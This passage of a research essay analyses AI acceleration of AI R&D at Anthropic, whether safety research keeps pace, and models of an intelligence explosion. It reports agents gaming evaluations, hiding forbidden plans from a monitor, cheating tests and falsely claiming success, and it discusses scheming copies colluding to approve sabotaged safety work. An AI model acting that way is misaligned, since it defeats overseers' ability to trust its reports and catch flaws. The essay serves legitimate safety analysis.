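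Tadepalli built the model mainly to find out under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating through software alone, which depends on how fast a and X rise as research proceeds. In the first months of a surplus, while the AI model itself is unchanged, the levels of a and X matter more than how fast they rise.

### What happened at Anthropic

By late 2026, outsiders had better evidence than interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, from August to October, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use, and the test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

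METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

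The choice of method matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty. Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Calculating the index with models from all developers, instead of Anthropic's alone, gives 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

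The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. The unreleased models rule out the view that progress made one jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. But as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that view. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's index, which relies on public models, still looks like a straight line.

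METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The 80% is the judgment of informed and independent people, but outsiders cannot check it because METR's reasons are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

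METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in mid-July. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version of the Risk Report was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

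### How much labor a doubled pace implies

If AI doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have increased research labor by much more. Cotra infers the increase in two steps. Growth in training compute contributes part of the improvement in any case, so the pace of software progress must more than double for the overall pace to double. She estimates that it rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. (The growth rates Lermen cites give 3.1.) Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labor. If the two are equally important and compute grows no faster than before, labor must increase by the square of the software speedup, which is a factor of 4 to 9.

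She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, after which each improvement takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12. Before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, Greenblatt's exponents give a range of 3.5 to 7.4, slightly lower than hers.

These numbers are large compared with researchers' estimates from a few months earlier. In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that AI was worth about as much to AI companies' research as a 1.55-fold increase in labor. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

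METR's earlier calculation from Anthropic's code, by Thomas Kwa, falls in between. Kwa asked how much more research a person produces when they write eight times as much code. The answer depends on how much code matters compared with the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking, writing and interpreting experiments. If code and the rest combine as labor and compute do in Greenblatt's formula, and code has a weight of one fifth, then eight times the code yields 8^0.2, or 1.5, times the research. A weight of one third yields 2 times the research, and a weight of one half yields 2.8 times. Kwa used a somewhat different calculation, but his factor of 2.3 to 2.7 corresponds to a weight of 40 to 48% in this formula.

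Kwa also guessed that research and development as a whole would double in speed when each researcher's gain reached about 3.5, possibly within a year or so. That matches Greenblatt's exponents, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. Four months later, METR found that models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, which is a higher bar by Cotra's reasoning.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

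Growth in experiment compute might explain the gap between a labor gain of 2.5 and one of 10. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips for testing. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies its experiment compute by K, the pace in Greenblatt's formula becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. AI labor then gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% unexplained.

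If compute grew in step with labor, the square in Cotra's calculation disappears. A labor gain of 2 to 3 times is then enough to explain the doubled pace, and Kwa's figure of 2.3 to 2.7 falls within that range.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that this doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Some of the staff METR interviewed described work that would need it. One described trying ten ideas to see which worked, and another said that only ideas and compute slowed them down now, no longer code.

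One weakness of the reply, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is that it assumes each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. The price probably rises, because Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from customers and training runs. By Tadepalli's calculation, though, AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the cost of another unit went up about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds the second very hard to believe of a company that constantly decides how to allocate its chips.

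This argument infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. Total spending can't confirm it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's annual rate of spending has grown roughly ninetyfold from $433 million in 2023. But compute was also growing quickly during the period that METR uses for comparison, so it can explain why progress sped up only if compute for experiments grew faster than before. If that compute had been growing fourfold a year and ended up at 2.5 times that trend, it grew tenfold in one year, which would have taken a large shift of chips from other uses. A smaller shift is more plausible, and would put AI's share between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

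METR did not expect a shortage of experiment compute or any other bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, because Anthropic can keep adding compute for research over that time. But a company that acquired a hundred times its research labor in a week would have to test the copies' ideas on the chips it already had, some of which would be running the copies.

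## Whether safety research can use the labor as well as capabilities research can

If a shortage of experiment compute holds back capabilities research, safety research might benefit more from the same AI copies, because much of it needs only small experiments or none. But safety results are harder to check, some of the research may have to proceed one step at a time, and people have more reason to distrust the AI that does it. Two studies at Anthropic in 2026 found that agents do well on safety problems that come with a score, but nobody has comparable evidence for problems without one.

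### Compute for experiments

Greenblatt expects safety research to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra compute, than capabilities research does. One reason to agree is that safety teams today seem to have a greater shortage of researchers than of chips. Another is that people could in principle do much of safety research as pure theory, while it's harder to see how anyone could improve models without experiments.

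Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which raises labor to the power 0.55, gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the exponent for safety research is 0.8 and that compute for experiments stays fixed. In the earlier example of a company that lets safety's share of labor fall from 10% to 1%, capabilities labor grows 110-fold and safety labor tenfold. Capabilities research then speeds up by a factor of 110^0.55, or about 13, and safety research by 10^0.8, or about 6. Safety research per step of capability falls to a little under half its previous level, rather than to the one eleventh implied by the growth in labor alone. If the company kept safety's share above about 2.5%, safety research would keep up with capabilities research. Safety could therefore do well with a fairly small share of the labor, but nobody has measured its exponent.

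Some safety experiments need little compute. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents proposed 1,601 training methods. At half an hour on one chip each, these would need about 800 chip-hours, which a fleet of a million chips supplies in about three seconds.

Other safety research needs a lot of compute. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Anthropic's researchers wrote that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the internal patterns that stand for concepts, would take much more compute than training the model did.

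Slow tests are a problem for both kinds of research. As models take on longer tasks, capabilities researchers will increasingly need tests that run for days to find out whether a new model is better. Safety researchers can still learn a lot from short tests, such as checking whether a monitor notices a flaw planted in a program. But some dangerous behavior may appear only in long tasks.

### Weak models supervising stronger ones

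If AI becomes more capable than humans, humans will have to train it on tasks they can't judge well. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the weak-to-strong experiment mentioned earlier, a small version of this problem. A weak model supervises a stronger one, the student. Anthropic explains that the weak model stands in for humans, and the student for the much smarter models they may one day have to oversee.

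In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The supervisor, with 0.5 billion parameters, labeled the training examples and got some wrong. The student, with 4 billion parameters, had to learn the task from those labels without copying the mistakes. The score was the share of the gap that the student closed between the supervisor's result and the result the student would get if trained on correct labels.

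The two researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week of tuning four published methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Each copy had its own isolated workspace, but they shared findings and code. Wen and colleagues gave the agents no fixed procedure, because agents had done worse with one in earlier trials.

The comparison favors the agents somewhat. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had more total working time. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they were partly optimizing against the test. Still, most of the agents' methods were fairly simple, and Wen and colleagues checked them in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

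The methods transferred unevenly. The best one also worked on two new tasks, judging answers to math problems and judging computer programs. Another worked for math but failed for code, because it relied heavily on the student's own initial guesses, which were much worse for code. The team also took a method that had closed 78% of the gap in the main task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only half a point, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's judgments poorly, and don't conclude that the method can't work at that scale.

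The agents also cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. For math, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct and used that instead of the supervisor's labels. For code, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also found that they could work out the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. After the team closed some loopholes, the agents found new ones.

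Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. A labor surplus would make this shift much sharper.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

By March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton had built an agent that reduced failures such as political bias with little human help (*A3*). A more ambitious August study by Chen and colleagues was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the result better.

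For each of the ten failures, the table shows how far the agents' best method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues later tried the chosen method on a larger model, and the table also shows how much larger that model was.

| Failure | Behavior to reduce | Gap closed | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
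| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
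| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score). The figures in the table are geometric means over three to five benchmarks, so they are lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%.

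Before each run, four agents surveyed the published research on the failure. The five research agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated these steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust the explanation afterward.
3. A monitor, which also runs Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or training examples from a stronger model.
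4. The agent trains a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and a separate program scores it.
5. The agent posts the result and the code for the others to build on.

The winning methods also worked on larger models and, for every failure, on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were close to the ones used in the search, such as the one for power seeking, which used new games from the same collection. Others were quite different, such as the one for prompt injection, which tested an agent using tools. The methods also improved behavior in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which one AI invents situations meant to provoke the failure and judges the response. The variety of benchmarks was important because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize.

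The improvements may have reduced general ability. An appendix to the web version by Chen and colleagues shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The automatic check missed these drops because it can only detect ones larger than about 11 to 13 points. None of the drops was statistically clear on its own, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

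The 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained a model with it three times. The agents beat the researchers on all seven failures. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

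For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. This appears to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, which exaggerates the difference. The agents kept the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. A better test would have given the researchers the same chips and two days to experiment.

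The agents would still be cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 per hour, while an agent cost about $4 per hour in inference. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours each cost about $960, not counting the cost of the chips used to train the models.

The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to what a developer would do with a surplus. The winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had optimized against the same kind of audit that produced the final scores of 65% and 72%, so the trial is weaker evidence of generalization than the main experiment.

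### What a good score leaves open

When a model scores better on a benchmark and on similar tests it hasn't seen, people can be fairly confident that it behaves better in situations like the ones tested. To decide whether a new model is safe, they also have to judge how it would behave in situations they can't test.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are crisp tasks. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as identifying whether a photo contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research is full of them.

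One of these tasks is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal. An 82% improvement on deception benchmarks is good evidence that a small model has become more honest under ordinary pressure, but much weaker evidence about a future model that lies only when it is sure nobody can find out.

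Another such task is combining many results into an overall estimate of whether the next model is safe. If the results share a mistaken assumption, the estimate can be badly wrong even when each experiment is sound.

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that few people would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test might see the name. They already misreport their work fairly often. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Reviewers can easily catch many such errors today, but that may change as the tasks get harder.

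In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can correct many of their mistakes in the same way, but not a mistake that leads a company to deploy a model that then takes control.

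Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to get good work from AI agents on tasks that people are bad at judging. A developer could train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. Or people could break a hard judgment into easier questions, for example by having two AIs debate it. Neither method is ready, because nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over without some way to judge the harder task, and someone still has to combine the answers to the easier questions into an overall judgment.

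A 2026 position paper, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, argues more broadly that structural barriers will keep alignment research from speeding up along with the capability of the models doing it. This can't be true of all alignment research, since agents made rapid progress on the ten failures once they had tests and chips. It is more plausible for the judgments Bowkis and colleagues describe, which lack a test that adding more agents would not provide.

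### Work that a machine can check completely

Mathematics shows how much AI labor people can use when checking the results is not a problem. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but proofs written for people skip many steps. Mathematicians had expected that writing out every step for Lean, a program that checks proofs, would take years.

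The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion tokens in total. At the earlier rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, that is about 100 years of full-time human thought. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to work on first. According to Anthropic's technical report, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

More labor alone was not enough in the first attempts, because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me, which maps the theorems and how they depend on one another. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and could search descriptions of existing theorems to avoid proving the same thing twice.

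People can use the result without trusting the agents, and could do so even if a scheming model had written the proof. Lean checked every step, and another program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in the standard library, so nobody has to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Copies could do some protective work that a machine can check, such as proving that a piece of security software meets its specification. But capabilities researchers also have tasks like this, such as making training code faster without changing its results. Much of the difficulty in alignment is working out what to prove, and nobody knows how to state "this model will not try to seize power" as a theorem about the model's parameters. The agents in the Fermat project had a written proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician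 with a five-year grant for the same project thinks the result reveals nothing new about mathematics.

### Research that takes time in sequence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that needs serial time because each step depends on the one before. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because 24 years is too short to finish the 25-year pieces.

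Soares thinks that observing how models behave is easier to do in parallel, while developing a theory of minds or finding the right concepts mostly takes serial time. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers who learned its tools without picking up its earlier mistakes.

He was writing about human researchers, but copies can also think faster. At 30 times human speed, a 25-year piece of work takes ten months, and copies could work on all four pieces at once. That assumes every step speeds up. If a tenth of each piece consists of experiments or human review that can't be sped up, the piece takes about three years and three months, most of it spent waiting. That is much longer than the 6 to 18 months in Cotra's picture of crunch time.

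Capabilities research also has serial steps, including long training runs. But developers already have methods that make models better every year, so they can continue without a new theory. If alignment needs a new theory, surplus AI labor helps capabilities research more than safety research. The difference is much smaller if developers can align each model with improved versions of current methods.

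The August study suggests that agents can get through many short steps quickly. Five agents tried about 150 methods in two days, or roughly thirty rounds each, and scores kept rising as the agents built on earlier results. This is a kind of serial work, but each step took half an hour and ended with a score, so it isn't evidence that agents could spend the equivalent of years developing a theory without scores.

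Parallel work might also make up for some missing depth. If research ideas vary enormously in value, the best of a thousand attempts could be far better than the best of ten, provided the attempts differ. In the April study, agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different direction, the agents improved faster and reached a higher score. But in August, five agents that started from five different human ideas did no better than agents that chose for themselves. Assigning different directions may help on only some problems, and a developer can't assume that each additional copy will contribute a new idea.

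### Copies that check other copies

With thousands of results arriving every day, people would have to rely on copies to review the work of other copies. A copy that starts fresh can catch a bug or a missing step, but it is much less likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training, because it shares the original copy's parameters and blind spots.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose n reviewers each estimate how safe a model is, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging those of

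n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. If ρ is 0.2, again just for illustration, a thousand copies are worth about five independent reviewers, and a million copies are worth hardly any more.

The same thing can happen with evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all rest on the same theory of how models work. To put numbers on this, suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50%, and each paper uses a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would pass every test in that case, ten passes only reduce the probability to about 9%. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

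Both Anthropic studies relied heavily on one family of models. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits. Agents used the same basic approach in 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy. The approach may simply have been a good one, but the overlap also shows how similar the work of many copies can be.

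Chen and colleagues report that the reviewers caught their own model cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the reviewers recognized, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

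Copies would also share any unwanted aims. If a model secretly wanted its successors to keep its goals, a copy reviewing safety research would have reason to approve work that another copy had sabotaged, even if the two had never communicated. A company can tolerate such a model more easily in capabilities research, where a hidden flaw usually makes the new model perform worse and so prompts someone to look for the cause. A flaw in a safety test may never be investigated, because it can make a model look safer.

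Developers could have another company's model, or an older model they trust more, review the work. This would help, but the reviews still wouldn't be fully independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases, and that separate research projects often rely on the same methods. The overlap can also grow suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every earlier result that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time.

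## How long the window would last

A labor surplus lets safety researchers get more done each month, but it may also leave them fewer months before dangerous models arrive. Whether they get more done in total depends more on the ratio between these two effects than on the length of the window.

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is y years away at today's pace. The surplus makes capabilities progress c times as fast and safety progress s times as fast. Then

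length of the window = y ÷ c

safety progress during the window = y × s ÷ c

The second result is in years of safety progress at today's pace. If y is 3, the formulas give:

| c | s | Window | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no surplus) | 1 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 6 | 6 months | 3 years |
| 6 | 3 | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 6 | 18 months | 9 years |

With c and s both at 6, the company does as much safety research in six months as it would have done in three years. With c at 6 and s at 3, safety research runs three times as fast as today but achieves only half as much as it would have without the surplus.

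If all capabilities progress comes from software, c is about 13 and s about 6 in the earlier example of a company that lets safety's share of labor fall from 10% to 1%. The window would last under three months and yield about 1.4 years of safety progress. Cotra's crunch time of 6 to 18 months corresponds to a c between 2 and 6 when y is 3. Nobody has a good estimate of y, and it matters as much as s does. If y were one year instead of three, every result in the table would be a third as large.

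### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the copies start safety work at full speed on the first day. Suppose the safety team instead needs two months to set up its projects and continues at today's pace in the meantime. At s = 6, the team would lose ten months of safety progress, which is about 9% of the total in the 18-month window but 28% in the six-month one. Hobbhahn's advice to prepare beforehand is therefore most useful if the window is short.

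Some work also takes the same time however many copies help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 review by researchers from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. A nine-month vaccination campaign fits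 into an 18-month window but not a six-month one, whatever s is.

Researchers may also be unable to study some failures until they have a model capable enough to exhibit them. Suppose a failure appears only in models that are less than a year from the dangerous level at today's pace. With c and s both at 6, researchers have two months to study it and can make one year's worth of progress. The other two years' worth of research happens before such models exist, so it can't go toward studying the failure.

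Finally, c probably rises during the window. If the first year's worth of capabilities progress happens at c = 2, the second at 6 and the third at 10, the window lasts about nine months, six of them spent on the first year's worth. Safety researchers would spend most of the window with its weakest models, which worsens the problem of late-appearing failures, and they would have the most capable assistants for the shortest time.

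### Estimates of c

In the first half of 2026, c was probably still close to 1. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. That would shorten a three-year window to two and a half years. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, a factor of about 2, would shorten it to a year and a half.

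These factors depend on which earlier pace one treats as normal. METR's baseline starts in 2024, when progress was already fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability began rising two to three times as fast around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

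The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and math, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If research follows the same pattern, c will rise before s, because much of safety research is hard to check.

The larger estimates of c are for a time when AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider the same 900-fold increase in labor that Forethought's interviewers asked about. They draw on those interviews, a survey about how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow researchers down, and a formula like Greenblatt's. For AI at roughly this level, these methods give software progress at 5 to 28 times its 2020–2024 pace.

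They estimate that software progress would be 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and hold compute fixed, so eight times the software progress makes c about 4. A window that would otherwise last three years would then last nine months. But their baseline is mostly the slower period before reasoning models, so the same future pace would be a smaller multiple of today's pace.

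### When progress would keep accelerating

After an initial jump, progress might keep speeding up without more chips or people, which would be a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the condition for one in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labor, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. An improvement in ability also counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice as many copies would. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the pace of progress depends on how many times the software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far, a number usually written as r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, keeps a constant pace if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

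Chan and colleagues turn this into a timetable. In their model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how strongly extra labor speeds up progress, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r = λ ÷ β. Using estimates by the researchers Ho and Whitfill, they set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take

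4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. Taken literally, the model also implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is impossible because software has limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that those limits are 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the software that first automates research.

The timetable depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the labor more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with copies duplicating each other's work and waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues leave out shortages of compute and data for simplicity. Davidson and Houlden include duplication and limited experiments, and their median assumptions amount to a λ of 0.3. At that λ and the same r, each doubling would take about 94% as long as the last, and progress would take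 about six years to become ten times as fast, instead of a year and a half.

The evidence on r is also weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. Then they lower it to a median of 1.2, mainly because compute would stop growing and because returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. These adjustments are much larger than the median's distance from 1, so the median is weak evidence about whether r is above or below 1.

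### Why the initial jump matters more

The length of the window depends more on the size of the initial jump than on whether progress keeps accelerating. At 4.5 months per doubling, three years of software progress is eight doublings. The table shows how long those eight doublings would take on a fixed stock of chips.

| Length of each doubling | No initial jump | Eightfold initial jump |
|---|---|---|
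| 76% of the one before | 17 months | 2 months |
| 94% of the one before | 30 months | 4 months |
| 110% of the one before | 51 months | 6 months |

In the bottom row, every doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no software intelligence explosion. Even so, a company that started with an eightfold jump would make three years of software progress in about six months. In the top row, an explosion without an initial jump would take almost a year and a half to produce the same progress. So if a labor surplus could produce a large jump, even someone who doubts that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself has reason to worry about a short window.

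Davidson and Houlden simulated many combinations of initial jump, returns and limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40% chance that they would compress it into four months. For ten or more years of progress, the chances were about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulations also assume that the company never lengthens the window by pausing to understand new developments or make its models safer.

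### Tadepalli's two conditions

Using a single value of r assumes that more copies and better copies are interchangeable. Tadepalli's task model replaces that value with two conditions, one on efficiency and one on capability. Efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips produces on the tasks AI can already do, and it has to more than double with each doubling of research effort. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. The tasks only humans can do put a ceiling on research, and that ceiling also has to more than double each time.

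Progress in efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves, research soon reaches the ceiling set by the AI's capability. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from past trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold per year and research labor about 2.4-fold. In logarithmic terms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

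The capability estimate starts from METR's measure of the length of tasks that models succeed at 50% of the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to some length and none above it, and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the length then lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in length to better software and the rest to more compute. Only the software part counts toward a software intelligence explosion, and it gives capability returns of 3.45.

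| | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the underlying data are noisy. The median capability returns in the simulations are only 2.01, because the plausible values for some inputs lie mostly below those used for the main estimate.

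The capability estimate may still be too high. METR's tasks are better defined than much of what researchers do, so AI could complete increasingly long test tasks while people still do more of the real research than the calculation implies.

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, and they are also harder to measure. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. According to one of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines, methods that help equally at every scale raised training efficiency only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, and nearly all the other gains came from methods that help more in larger training runs. If a company with a fixed stock of chips could count only on methods that help equally at every scale, efficiency returns would be about 0.1, which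 would rule out an explosion. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about past estimates of r, which come from a period when compute was growing rapidly.

Besides experiment compute, the model leaves out AI with better research judgment than the best people, which could speed progress up.

### Limits on how short the window can get

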